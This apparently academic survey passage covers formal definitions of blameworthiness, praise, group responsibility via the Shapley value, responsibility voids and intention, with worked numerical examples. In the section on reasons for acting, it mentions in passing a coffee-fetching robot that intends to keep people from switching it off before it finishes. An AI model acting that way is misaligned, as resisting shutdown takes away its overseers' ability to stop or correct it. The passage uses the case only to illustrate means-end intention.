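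| Would a human working alone have made the same error? | Did the AI flag the case? | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |
| Yes | No | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |
| Yes | Yes | The human |

In the second row, flagging the case would have changed nothing. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin still hold the AI responsible, because they think it should always have considered that a human might do better. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat the doctor similarly, in that the score depends on what the agent should have expected. But Qi, Schölkopf and Jin's view seems too strict if the AI had good evidence that human reviewers would make the same mistake.

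### Why praise is not the reverse of blame

Suppose Bob does nothing and Tom lives. Bob could have shot Tom, so the blame formula gives him a degree of 1 for Tom's survival, but nobody would praise him for it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore measure an action's praiseworthiness by comparing it only with a default action $a_0$, typically doing nothing.

A costly alternative reduces blame, but a good deed deserves more praise if it was costly, especially if the agent risked death. The agent should not get extra credit for unnecessary effort, such as effort that mainly served another purpose, so the definition uses the cost of the least costly action that would have been at least as effective. Praise also requires that the agent intended the outcome, whereas people are often blamed for outcomes they did not intend.

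The formula in the full paper seems to contain a slip, because it gives values above 1 in just the cases where the authors wanted to avoid them. A version that fits their explanation is

$$pw_M(a,\varphi) = \delta + (1-\delta) \times \max\Big(0,\; \min_{a'} \frac{c(a') - c(a_0)}{M}\Big),$$

where $\delta$ compares $a$ with the default, the minimum covers every action at least as effective as $a$, and $M$ plays the part of $N$. If a rescuer raises Tom's chance of survival by 0.5 at a cost of 40, and $M$ is 100, the degree of praise is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$. If a telephone call costing 5 would have worked as well, it falls to 0.525. When no cheaper action is available, an enormous sacrifice earns nearly full praise even if it barely helps. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner hoped to test how people actually assign praise in such cases.

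### Each fisherman escapes blame

In the lake example, a fisherman's overfishing makes a difference only if exactly nine others overfish, so $\delta$ is the probability he assigns to that. If he is certain that everyone else will overfish, his degree of blameworthiness is 0.

The fisherman's blame is small even if he is less pessimistic. If he thinks each of the other ninety-nine has an independent 20% chance of overfishing, he expects about twenty of them to overfish, and the probability that exactly nine do is about 0.0017. The cost of holding back reduces his blame a little further. If all hundred men have these beliefs, their degrees of blameworthiness add up to less than 0.2, although together they killed the fish.

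Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find it "somewhat disconcerting" that each fisherman's degree of blame can be far below the equal share of 1/100 that we might intuitively give him. The more fishermen there are, and the further the expected catch exceeds what the lake can bear, the lower each man's blame. Judging each man by the beliefs he should reasonably have held does not raise his blame, because his beliefs about the others are already correct. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner propose treating the fishermen as a single agent, whose blame is close to 1, and then dividing that blame among them.

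### Beckers's alternative

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, gives a definition of responsibility that does not exempt such agents. He treats responsibility as weaker than blame or praise and a precondition for both, so he leaves out cost and whether the outcome was good or bad. He also assumes that an AI system controls its actions whenever its program runs correctly. An agent who performs $a$ is then responsible for an outcome if two conditions hold.

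- **Causal condition.** The action caused the outcome. Beckers starts from the idea that a cause is a necessary element of a set of events that suffices for the outcome, and allows chains of such causes. He adds that some alternative action would not have caused the outcome along the same chain or part of it.
- **Epistemic condition.** The agent believed that some alternative would have made the outcome less likely. Failing that, the agent believed that some alternative would have left the outcome equally likely but made the agent's own action less likely to be a cause of it.

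The second part of the epistemic condition is adapted from the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, who ask only whether the agent could have reduced the chance of causing the outcome. Beckers argues that this can't be the main test. In his example, an assassin can flip a switch that guarantees an explosion that would otherwise have a probability of 0.6. Because of how the detonators are wired, flipping it lowers the probability that his choice causes the explosion, from 0.6 to 0.4. Braham and van Hees's condition would therefore excuse him for making the explosion certain.

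Beckers disagrees with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner about a firing squad of ten trained marksmen, each certain that the others will kill the victim. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, each marksman's degree of blameworthiness is 0, because none thinks he can change the probability of death. Beckers finds it unacceptable that nobody should be responsible. On his definition, every marksman whose shot helps to kill the victim is responsible, because the marksman could have avoided being a cause without making the death any more likely.

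Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had already defended their answer for a similar case, Harry Frankfurt's story of Jones, who poisons Smith. Unknown to Jones, a man called Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith if he had not poisoned him. If Jones had been certain of this, his degree of blameworthiness would be 0, even though he intended the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable, just as a person who votes for a candidate is not to blame for the result if the army is certain to install that candidate whatever the voters do. But they add that such certainty is rarely justified, and any doubt makes the degree positive.

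The reply is more convincing for the voter than for the firing squad. If each marksman has an independent 1% chance of missing, the chance that all nine others miss is $10^{-18}$, so doubt about the others makes a marksman's blame positive but negligible. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner can also point to his intention as a separate ground for holding him morally responsible.

Beckers's own degree of responsibility is the increase in the believed probability of the outcome plus $\alpha$ times the increase in the believed probability of causing it, where $\alpha$ is a weight. A marksman who is certain that the victim will die whether or not he shoots, and certain that his shot will help to cause the death, has degree $0 + \alpha \times 1 = \alpha$. Beckers doesn't give $\alpha$ a value, so it is an open choice, like $N$, and the marksman's degree is not fully settled.

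The two measures agree about many other cases. Suppose one assassin almost always shoots and another almost never does, but this time both shoot, and either shot alone would have killed the victim. The reliable assassin expected the other to hold back, so he expected his own shot to make more difference, and both measures give him the higher score. If it had taken both shots to kill the victim, the hesitant assassin would get the higher score. Beckers reports that experiments by Kirfel and Lagnado found the same pattern in people's judgments.

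### Objections to the causal part

Beckers also objects to using the modified Halpern-Pearl definition of cause as the causal condition. In one case, A loads B's gun, expecting B to shoot a prisoner. B doesn't shoot, so C, who shoots only if B doesn't, kills the prisoner. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, A's loading and B's failure to shoot are jointly a cause of the death, so A is part of a cause even though nobody fired the gun he loaded. In another case, which Beckers takes from Rosenberg and Glymour, a gang leader orders his gang to join him in shooting someone, and they all fire at once. The Halpern-Pearl definition counts only the leader as a cause, because the others' shots depend on his decision. Beckers's own definition counts the whole gang as causes but not A, which seems right in both cases.

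These objections do not affect the blame formula, which does not use actual causation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also say that another counterfactual definition of causation could replace theirs without changing the rest of their account.

Beckers's causal condition has its own problem in the lake example, because its result depends on which variables the model includes. If the death of the fish depends directly on the hundred choices, each man's overfishing is a cause, and each man is responsible even if he was certain about what the others would do. If we add a variable for the number who overfish, nobody is responsible. If fisherman 1 had held back, his restraint would have been a necessary part of what made the number exactly 99, and 99 overfishers still kill the fish. Holding back would therefore have caused the deaths along the same chain, so the causal condition is not met.

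Beckers has since proposed a different approach to causation in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025). He criticises the field's reliance on ambiguous examples and inconsistent intuitions, and argues that we should instead use claims about actual causes to test whether the causal models we consider plausible include the true one.

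## Group blame and how it is divided among members

Friedenberg and Halpern formalized the idea of blaming the fishermen as a single agent. They compare what happened with what the group could have brought about by coordinating, reduce the blame if coordination would have been costly, and divide the remaining blame among the members using the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory.

### What the group could have done

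The fishermen could have coordinated in many ways, such as lobbying politicians for a limit on catches, installing sensors to monitor each man's fishing, or going out together on a boat to build a sense of shared duty to the lake. A causal model of all these efforts would be very hard to write, so Friedenberg and Halpern compare only their results. Each way of coordinating produces a probability distribution over what happens on the lake, and the modeller assigns that distribution a cost.

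Let $\mathcal{E}_1$ be the epistemic state that describes the situation as it was, and $\mathcal{E}_2$ one that a group $G$ could have brought about. If $\delta$ is the amount by which the outcome $\varphi$ was more probable under $\mathcal{E}_1$ than under $\mathcal{E}_2$, or 0 if it was not, the group's degree of blameworthiness relative to $\mathcal{E}_2$ is

$$gb_N(G,\mathcal{E}_1,\mathcal{E}_2,\varphi) = \delta \times \frac{N - \max\big(c(G,\mathcal{E}_2) - c(G,\mathcal{E}_1),\, 0\big)}{N}.$$

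The cost $c(G,\mathcal{E})$ covers both the coordination and the members' own actions afterwards. As with individual blame, $N$ determines how much costs matter, and the overall degree of blame is the maximum over all alternatives the group could have reached.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the fish were certain to die and that a system of sensors and fines would have cut the probability of their dying to 0.1 at an extra cost of 200. With $N = 1{,}000$, the fishermen's degree of blameworthiness as a group is $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. If no two of them spoke the same language and the same system would have cost 950, the degree falls to 0.045. Whether they wanted to coordinate does not affect the result, which depends only on whether they could have done so and at what cost.

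Smaller groups also have their own degrees of blame, since a few powerful fishermen might have been able to impose fines on everyone else. A group's degree of blame is never lower than that of any group within it, because the larger group could have let the smaller one act for it.

The formula does not model how coordination comes about. Somebody has to call the meeting, the others have to turn up, and each man may be tempted to cheat on the agreement. The modeller has to supply a cost function that accounts for all of this. A causal game could model part of the process. With the payoffs used earlier for the lake, any fine above 1 would make holding back every man's best response, so the modeller could calculate the effect of the fine instead of assuming it.

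A group has no obvious beliefs of its own, so it is also unclear whose beliefs to use. Friedenberg and Halpern allow either one member's beliefs or the beliefs that society considers reasonable.

### The Shapley value

To divide the group's blame, Friedenberg and Halpern propose three axioms:

- **Efficiency.** The members' shares add up to the blame of the whole group.
- **Symmetry.** Renaming the agents changes nobody's share, so agents in interchangeable positions get the same amount.
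- **Strong monotonicity.** If an agent adds at least as much blame to every possible group in one scenario as in another, the agent's share is at least as large in the first scenario.

The economist Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value satisfies all three. To calculate it, imagine that the agents join the group one at a time. Record how much each raises the group's blame on joining, and average over every possible order. If there are $n$ agents and $gb(G)$ is the blame of group $G$, agent $j$'s share is

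$$\sum_{G \text{ containing } j} \frac{(|G|-1)!\,(n-|G|)!}{n!}\,\big[gb(G) - gb(G \text{ without } j)\big].$$

Take a smaller lake where Ann, Ben and Carl fish and the fish are certain to die unless somebody acts. All three could agree on a limit cheaply, but any smaller group would have to spend money on restraining the rest. With invented costs and $N = 100$, the degrees of group blame are:

| Group | Lowest probability that the fish die | Extra cost | Group blame |
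|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.5 | 40 | 0.3 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Carl | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ann and Ben | 0.2 | 25 | 0.6 |
| Ann and Carl | 0.5 | 40 | 0.3 |
| Ben and Carl | 0.5 | 40 | 0.3 |
| All three | 0 | 10 | 0.9 |

There are six orders in which they could join:

| Order | Ann adds | Ben adds | Carl adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben, Carl | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Ann, Carl, Ben | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Ben, Ann, Carl | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
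| Ben, Carl, Ann | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Carl, Ann, Ben | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Carl, Ben, Ann | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.45** | **0.30** | **0.15** |

Three simpler rules each break one of the axioms. Blaming members only for what they could have done alone gives Ann 0.3 and the others nothing, which leaves 0.6 of the group's blame unassigned. Adding members in a single fixed order assigns all of the blame, but makes the shares depend on who comes first. Equal division gives everyone 0.3 but violates strong monotonicity, because if Ann and Ben could have achieved more together, Carl's share would rise even though he added no more to any group than before.

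In the original lake example, the hundred fishermen are interchangeable, so each one's share is one hundredth of the group's blame. If the group's degree of blame is 0.72, each fisherman's share is 0.0072. Such a share shrinks as the group grows, even if every member behaves as before.

The same rule can divide responsibility when agents differ in what they can do. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, two cars approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. If both had braked, the first would still have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. The chance of a crash would then have been 0.12, so the rule divides a responsibility of 0.88 between them.

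If the first car brakes, the chance of a crash falls from 1 to 0.2 when the second car does not brake, and from 0.6 to 0.12 when it does. These reductions average 0.64, and the same calculation gives 0.24 for the second car. The first car is more responsible because, with its better grip, it could have reduced the risk more.

Calculating each agent's share exactly requires a value for every possible group, which means 128 groups for seven agents and $2^{100}$ for a hundred, unless symmetry simplifies the calculation. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains teams of AI agents and approximates each agent's share by removing that agent and measuring how much the result changes. This approximation fails when an outcome has more causes than were needed to produce it. The fish would still die if any one fisherman were removed, so every fisherman would get a share of 0.

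If either of two agents' work would have been enough, the Shapley value splits the credit equally between them, because each comes first in half of the possible orders. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), which proposes Shapley values for teams of language models, makes a similar mistake when it states that an agent gains almost no credit by duplicating another's work.

### A committee that rejects a bill

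Friedenberg and Halpern illustrate their definitions with a committee of seven voting on a bill that needs four votes to pass. Everyone thinks passing the bill would be better, but some members have private reasons to vote no, such as the opinions of their constituents. Five vote no, and the bill fails.

The first member believed that each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also believed that $n$ members could raise everyone else's chance by $5n$ percentage points through social pressure, at a cost of $100n$, and that changing her own vote would cost another 2,000. The other members' beliefs each differ from hers in one respect, except that the sixth shares her beliefs but voted yes:

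| Member | Difference from the first member | Group blame | Member's own share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| 2 | Changing her own vote costs 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| 3 | Pressure adds only $3n$ points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| 4 | Pressure costs $150n$ | 0.361 | 0.068 |
| 5 | The others start at 40% | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| 6 | She voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

The paper does not state $N$, but $N = 5{,}000$ reproduces its figures. If all seven members had applied pressure, the first member would have expected the bill's chance of passing to rise from 0.544 to 0.998. The pressure would have cost 700, so the group's blame is $0.453 \times 4{,}300/5{,}000 = 0.390$. This plan doesn't require paying the first member to change her vote, so lowering that cost leaves the group's blame unchanged. Her vote matters more in smaller groups. Acting alone, the first member has a degree of blame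 of 0.196, and the second has 0.298.

The third member has a larger share of the blame than the first, although she considers the group less blameworthy. Each additional person can add more when pressure is weak. Given the first member's beliefs, six colleagues could have made the bill almost certain to pass without her, so she adds only 0.003 by joining them. The third member adds 0.026, given her own beliefs. The third member also adds more than the first by joining a single colleague, 0.135 against 0.115, because the colleague's pressure is a poorer substitute for her own vote. These gains outweigh her slightly lower degree of blameworthiness when acting alone.

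The sixth member gets some blame despite voting yes, because she could also have pressured the others. The individual shares do not add up to any of the group totals, because each row of the table uses a different member's beliefs. The efficiency axiom applies only when all the shares are calculated from the same beliefs and costs.

### Teams that act over time

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, consider teams whose members make many decisions in sequence and share one reward. They seek to explain the team's shortfall, which is the difference between the best expected reward it could have achieved and the expected reward under its actual policies. They also calculate how much each subgroup could have improved the reward while everyone else kept to their policies.

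Efficiency and symmetry are among the properties they ask of a blame rule, and strong monotonicity appears as "contribution monotonicity". They add four others:

- **Validity.** The total blame never exceeds the shortfall.
- **Rationality.** No subgroup gets more blame than the improvement it could have made by itself.
- **Invariance.** An agent who adds nothing to any group's possible improvement gets no blame.
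- **Performance monotonicity.** If an agent switches to a policy that does at least as well alongside the others' actual policies, its blame does not rise.

The paper compares five rules for dividing blame. *Marginal contribution* blames each agent for the improvement it could have made alone. The *Banzhaf index* resembles the *Shapley value*, another of the five, but gives every group equal weight. *Max-efficient rationality* assigns as much blame as it can without violating rationality. *Average participation*, which the paper introduces, divides each group's possible improvement equally among the members who could make a difference to some group, then averages over all groups. All five rules satisfy invariance.

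| Rule | Validity | Efficiency | Rationality | Symmetry | Contribution monotonicity | Performance monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-efficient rationality | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Marginal contribution | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley value | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Banzhaf index | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Average participation | Yes | Weaker form | No | Yes | No | Weaker form |

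No rule can fill every column. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity are jointly impossible.

The Shapley value can penalise good performance. In an invented example, two robots carry a load. If the first takes a short cut, the team earns 10 if the second lifts its end over a step and 3 if it does not. If the first goes the long way, the team earns 4 regardless. The second robot never lifts its end, so the team earns more if the first goes the long way. Yet going the long way raises the first robot's Shapley blame from 0.5 to 3, because it rules out the 10 that the two could have earned if both had acted differently.

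The same problem appeared in the experiments. In one, an agent moved a figure across a grid of hazards, and a second agent could overrule it, with a penalty for doing so. The second agent planned using an estimate of how the first would behave, and its plan was best when the estimate was correct. Its blame was lowest in that case under marginal contribution and average participation, but not under the Shapley value or the Banzhaf index.

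A second experiment varied how much coordination the team needed. Four agents could earn a reward only if at least $m$ of them chose the lower of two paths, and all four always chose the upper one. When $m$ was 1, marginal contribution assigned each agent blame equal to the entire shortfall, or four times the shortfall in total. When $m$ was 2, marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame, while the Banzhaf index assigned a total of one and a half times the shortfall. The total assigned by average participation fell as $m$ rose. Only the Shapley value assigned a total equal to the shortfall for every $m$.

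The lake example is an extreme version of this experiment, because 91 men must change before the fish survive. If we count only the survival of the fish, marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assign no blame. The Banzhaf index and average participation assign less than a trillionth of the total, since hardly any possible groups have at least 91 members. The Shapley value still gives each man one hundredth. This violates rationality, because any 90 of the men together bear 90% of the blame even though they could not have saved the fish. Friedenberg and Halpern accept this, and require the shares to match the group's blame only for the group as a whole.

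An investigator may also be unsure what policies the agents were following. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose "Blackstone consistency", which requires that this uncertainty never increase any agent's blame. The name refers to the jurist who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In their tests, calculating the Shapley value from a best guess of the policies typically gave an agent too much blame, and the error grew with the uncertainty. Giving each agent the lowest blame compatible with the evidence avoided this, but left more of the shortfall unassigned.

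### Whether blame can be divided

The philosopher David Cooper argued in 1968 that a group can be responsible in a way that does not divide among its members. He compared such a group to a delicious stew, whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine and not from a specific amount that each one contributes. Friedenberg and Halpern observe that Cooper would apparently reject the efficiency axiom.

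The Shapley value allows for interaction, since a member's contribution can depend on who else is in the group. However, it averages a member's contributions over hypothetical groups. That average always exists, but it may not describe anything the member did in the actual group. The shares are easier to defend as a fair way to divide blame than as a measurement of what each member did.

Another objection comes from the legal rule of joint and several liability, under which a victim can recover the full damages from any one of several wrongdoers. This suggests that each is fully to blame. Friedenberg and Halpern reply that legal penalties also depend on other considerations, and that degrees of blame still matter when the defendant who paid seeks contributions from the rest.

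Legal scholars have used the Shapley value to divide liability among members of a group. In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez (2016) consider wrongdoers who add to the harm one after another. They show that a weighted Shapley value matches the two steps in an influential American summary of tort law, which divides damages first by causation and then by responsibility. *Responsibility based allocation of cartel damages* (2023) argues for using the unweighted value to divide the compensation that companies in a cartel owe their victims.

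The choice of rule also affects how people behave beforehand. Lando and Schweizer (2021), in *Causation and the incentives of multiple injurers*, begin with liability under the but-for test. If either of two careless people would have caused the whole injury alone, neither is liable, so each may be careless because he expects the other to be. The fishermen reason similarly. Dividing the damages by the Shapley value makes each careless person liable for a share, so he can no longer escape liability because the other was careless too.

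### Responsibility voids

Many authors call a responsibility gap, like the one in the clemency procedure, a responsibility void. The efficiency axiom rules out voids by assumption whenever the group has any blame. Authors who start from individual responsibility must check whether voids occur.

Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, hold a person responsible for an outcome if the person contributed causally to it and had an option that was less likely to do so. In their example, two friends arrange to meet but forget to say where. Each picks one of two equally likely places, and they pick different ones. Neither is responsible for the failed meeting, since the other place was no more likely to be right. On Friedenberg and Halpern's definition, the friends' blame depends on whether they could have coordinated. If a cheap telephone call would have cut the chance of missing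 each other from 1/2 to 0, the pair's blame is about 0.5, and each friend's share is about 0.25.

Braham and van Hees prove that a decision procedure that never produces a void must either have a dictator, who can force any outcome, or allow "fragmentation", where different people are responsible for different features of the result. For example, a hiring committee splits evenly between Alice, Ben and Charlie, and the chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. Alice and Ben are social choice theorists, and Charlie is an econometrician. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the appointment of a social choice theorist but not for the appointment of a man, and the reverse is true of the member who voted for Charlie.

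Braham and van Hees prefer fragmentation to voids or dictators, but they admit that it makes responsibility harder to see and easier to dispute.

The most debated example is the discursive dilemma. *The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021) describes a committee of three that will invite a job candidate if a majority considers her good at research, a majority considers her good at teaching, and a majority expects her to do her administrative work. Each member thinks she fails a different criterion, so all three oppose inviting her. But she still has a majority on every criterion, so the committee invites her.

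The philosopher Philip Pettit concluded that nobody is responsible if the invitation turns out to be a mistake. Braham and van Hees disagree, because each member could have voted no on every criterion to keep her out. Whether there is a void therefore depends on whether members may vote against their honest opinions. Even if they may, some procedures produce a void, but Duijf and Van De Putte prove that this one never does, and neither does any other in which, roughly, each criterion counts in only one direction.

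Responsibility can also depend on when members decide. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) describes three factories whose pollution kills fish. If they decide at the same time, none of them is individually responsible, whatever each one does. If they decide in sequence, the third factory is responsible in some cases, but in others there is still no factory that is individually responsible.

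Concentrating power closes responsibility gaps, in which no individual is responsible for a group's decision. In an example from *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, a dean avoids making an unpopular decision by handing it to a committee of three. No committee member can guarantee either result alone, but the dean could have, so the dean is responsible for whatever the committee chooses.

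### How people assign blame when cooperation breaks down

In *Go fishing! Responsibility judgments when cooperation breaks down*, Allen, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2015) tested how people judge the members of a group that fails to coordinate. In their story, three fishermen live in a village whose only road is blocked by one, two or three fallen trees. Each man either fishes or goes to clear the road, without knowing what the others will do. His strength, from 1 to 3, is both the number of trees he can clear and the number of sacks of fish he can catch. The three share the proceeds equally but can sell nothing if the road stays blocked.

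In the first experiment, 50 people judged what one fisherman should do. Their answers closely matched a model in which each man works out what the others are likely to do and responds to that. For example, when three trees block the road and the men have strengths of 3, 1 and 2, the strongest man can clear it alone, or the other two can clear it together. The model gives the strongest man a 93% chance of going to the road, and people's answers averaged 82%.

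In the second experiment, 60 people rated how much each man was to blame when the group did worse than it could have. Allen and colleagues compared the ratings with how surprising the man's choice was under the model from the first experiment. They also compared them with his pivotality, which is Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility applied to the group's failure to reach its best result.

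| Explanation of blame | Correlation, all cases | Correlation, cases where the group earned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Surprising choice | 0.846 | 0.700 |
| Pivotality | 0.823 | 0.658 |
| Both, weighted 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.914 | 0.870 |

The combined model has an extra adjustable weight, which helps it fit, but the improvement is large where the group earned nothing. People blamed a man less than the combined model predicted if his surprising choice turned out to be the only reason the group earned anything. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) studied how such judgments also depend on how easily someone else could have taken the person's place.

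In these ratings, whether a member did what the others could reasonably expect mattered at least as much as pivotality, but Friedenberg and Halpern's formula has no term for it. The experiment does not test their central idea, however, because the three fishermen could not communicate and the difficulty of coordinating never varied. Friedenberg and Halpern planned experiments on whether people blame a group less when coordination seems harder.

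## Intention as the reason for choosing an action

People usually blame someone more for harm he meant to do than for harm he merely expected. A degree of blameworthiness does not measure this difference. Someone who diverts the trolley from five people to one is equally blameworthy, by this measure, for the one death whether he wanted to save the five or to kill the one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore define intention separately.

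The first step is to determine whether the agent intended the action at all. He did if he had an alternative and expected the action to be at least as good for him as any other. A person with epilepsy does not intend a seizure, because he has no alternative. In a story by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, a man driving to his uncle's house to kill him gets so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. The nephew wanted his uncle dead, but he did not know who the pedestrian was and would have preferred not to hit a stranger, so on this definition he did not intend to run anyone over.

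Most of the difficulty lies in deciding which results of a deliberate action the agent intended.

### Results and side effects

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance. He knows that the fire will also destroy Alice's car, and it does. To find out whether he intended a result, we can ask whether he would still have started the fire if that result had been certain to happen anyway. He would have had no reason to start it if the insurer had been going to pay regardless, but he would still have started it if Alice's car had been going to burn regardless. Bob therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

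An outcome was an agent's reason for choosing an action if some other action would have been at least as good for the agent had that outcome been guaranteed whatever the agent did.

The test covers means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, work the espresso machine and keep people from switching it off before it finishes. It intends all of these steps, because it could skip any step that was certain to happen without its effort. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that people likewise cannot intend an end without intending the means they consider necessary.

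### Why the definition needs sets of outcomes

An agent can have several reasons for an action, none of which would have been enough alone. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate this with Louis, who plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. Rufus stands between Louis and an inheritance. In one version, Louis gains 100 if Rufus dies and nothing from Sibella's death. In another, he gains 50 from each death. In both, he loses 200 if he goes to jail.

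Suppose the bomb is certain to kill both and carries a 10% risk of jail, a figure invented here. Planting it is then worth $100 - 20 = 80$ in either version. The value of not planting it depends on which deaths would happen anyway:

| Deaths that would happen anyway | Louis gains only from Rufus's death | Louis gains from both deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Rufus's | 100 | 50 |
| Sibella's | 0 | 50 |
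| Both | 100 | 100 |

If Louis gains only from Rufus's death, he would leave the bomb at home once he knew Rufus would die anyway. If he gains from both deaths, knowing that just one would happen anyway is not enough to make him leave it. Under a test that considered one outcome at a time, he would therefore count as intending neither death.

The definition therefore looks for a set of outcomes. Let $o'_a$ be the values that a set of variables $O'$ would take if the agent did $a$, let $u$ be the agent's utility, and let $REF(a)$ be the reference set, which contains the alternatives to $a$ that we choose to consider. The agent intends to affect a variable by doing $a$ if the variable belongs to a set $O'$ for which

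$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_{A \leftarrow a}\big] \;\leq\; \max_{a' \in REF(a)} \mathbb{E}\big[u_{A \leftarrow a',\; O' \leftarrow o'_a}\big]$$

and no smaller part of $O'$ satisfies the same inequality. Without this minimality condition, Louis would intend Sibella's death even when he gained nothing from it, because the certainty of both deaths would also keep him at home.

Whether a person intends an outcome depends on which variables the model includes. In the loop version of the trolley problem, the side track rejoins the main one, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man on the side track. Most people consider it less permissible to pull the lever in this version than in the ordinary one. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, the person intends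 the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable is appropriate if the person cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

Minimality can also exclude outcomes that an agent intends. Suppose a student studies for an exam because good grades are worth 10 to her and will also get her a job worth 10. The effort subtracts 1, so studying is worth 19. If the job were certain, not studying would be worth only 10, but if the grades were certain, the job would follow and not studying would be worth 20. The grades alone therefore satisfy the inequality, and the definition implies that she does not intend to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, who credit Sander Beckers with the example, add a variable for her sense of accomplishment at getting good grades. The definition then implies that she intends both the job and the sense of accomplishment, but someone has to notice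 that the model needs the extra variable.

### Which alternatives to consider

Daniel, a philanthropist, values each school and each clinic he supports at 1. One programme would support five schools and four clinics, and another would support two schools and five clinics. Each costs him 1 to run. He chooses the first programme, which is worth 8 to him after the cost, compared with 6 for the second and 0 for doing nothing.

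Under the definition, whether Daniel intends to support both schools and clinics, as he seems to, depends on the reference set. If the set includes the other programme, he intends to support schools but not clinics. With five schools certain anyway, he could switch to the other programme and get $5 + 5 - 1 = 9$, so the schools alone satisfy the inequality. With four clinics certain, switching would get him only 5. If the only alternative is to do nothing, he intends both. The schools alone would leave him with 5 and the clinics alone with 4, both less than 8, but together they would give him 9.

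Sometimes an action should be compared with alternatives other than doing nothing. Suppose a man can save George, or save Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes. He values each life at 10 and the shoes at 10.5, and loses 1 for the trouble of any rescue. He saves George. If we compare this choice with doing nothing, he intends only to save George. If we add the rescue of Tom and Jim to the reference set, he also intends to keep his shoes clean, because he would have saved the two men if that had not ruined his shoes.

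Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest choosing alternatives that are appropriate from some reasonable point of view, such as the least costly action or the one society considers best. People could still disagree about which alternatives to include. In a trial, the prosecution could add the rescue of Tom and Jim to the reference set and the defence could leave it out, and they would reach different conclusions about the same man.

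The definition also fails when some alternative is as good as the chosen action. The inequality then holds even with nothing made certain, so the smallest set is empty and the agent intends nothing. An assassin who would earn the same fee for killing either of two people would not intend the death of the one he shot, unless the reference set excluded the other killing.

### Intending an outcome in a particular context

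The definition so far identifies which variables an agent intends to affect. A surgeon who removes part of a patient's lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but she does not intend the patient's death, even if the operation causes it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add two conditions for intending a particular outcome. The agent must consider the outcome possible, and no other possible value of the variable may have a higher expected utility for her. They concede that "hopes" is a better word than "intends" when the best outcome is unlikely, as when somebody buys a lottery ticket.

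Ward and colleagues object to the condition that the outcome be the best one. Their example is an algorithm that recommends videos and gets a reward of 1 if the user watches. Half of the users like comedy and half like drama. They watch anything that matches their taste or is addictive. The algorithm shows everybody addictive videos. Occasionally a user falls asleep with the app running. This gives the algorithm an even higher reward, but it cannot influence whether this happens.

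The earlier definition seems to give the wrong result for two outcomes. It implies that the algorithm intends the user to be asleep, because that is the best possible outcome, even though the algorithm has no control over whether the user sleeps. It also implies that the algorithm does not intend ordinary watching, even though that is the reason it chooses the videos it does.

The revised definition drops the condition and specifies the contexts in which an agent intends an outcome. Suppose an agent follows policy $\pi$. Take a set of variables $Y$ and, for each of them, a set of contexts, and write $W$ for all these sets of contexts together. The agent intentionally causes the values of $Y$ in those contexts if some alternative policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

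$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U_{Y_\pi \mid W}\big]$$

and no smaller choice of variables or contexts would do. The right-hand side is the expected utility of $\hat\pi$ when, in the contexts in $W$ only, the variables in $Y$ keep the values they would have had under $\pi$. As before, an outcome also counts if it belongs to a larger set that passes.

If sleeping users are ignored, the addictive policy is worth 1 and showing everybody comedies is worth 1/2. If drama fans were certain to watch anyway, comedies for everybody would also be worth 1, so the algorithm intends drama fans to watch. The same comparison with dramas for everybody shows that it intends comedy fans to watch. A sleeping user brings the same reward under every policy, so minimality removes the contexts in which users fall asleep, and the algorithm does not intend anyone to do so.

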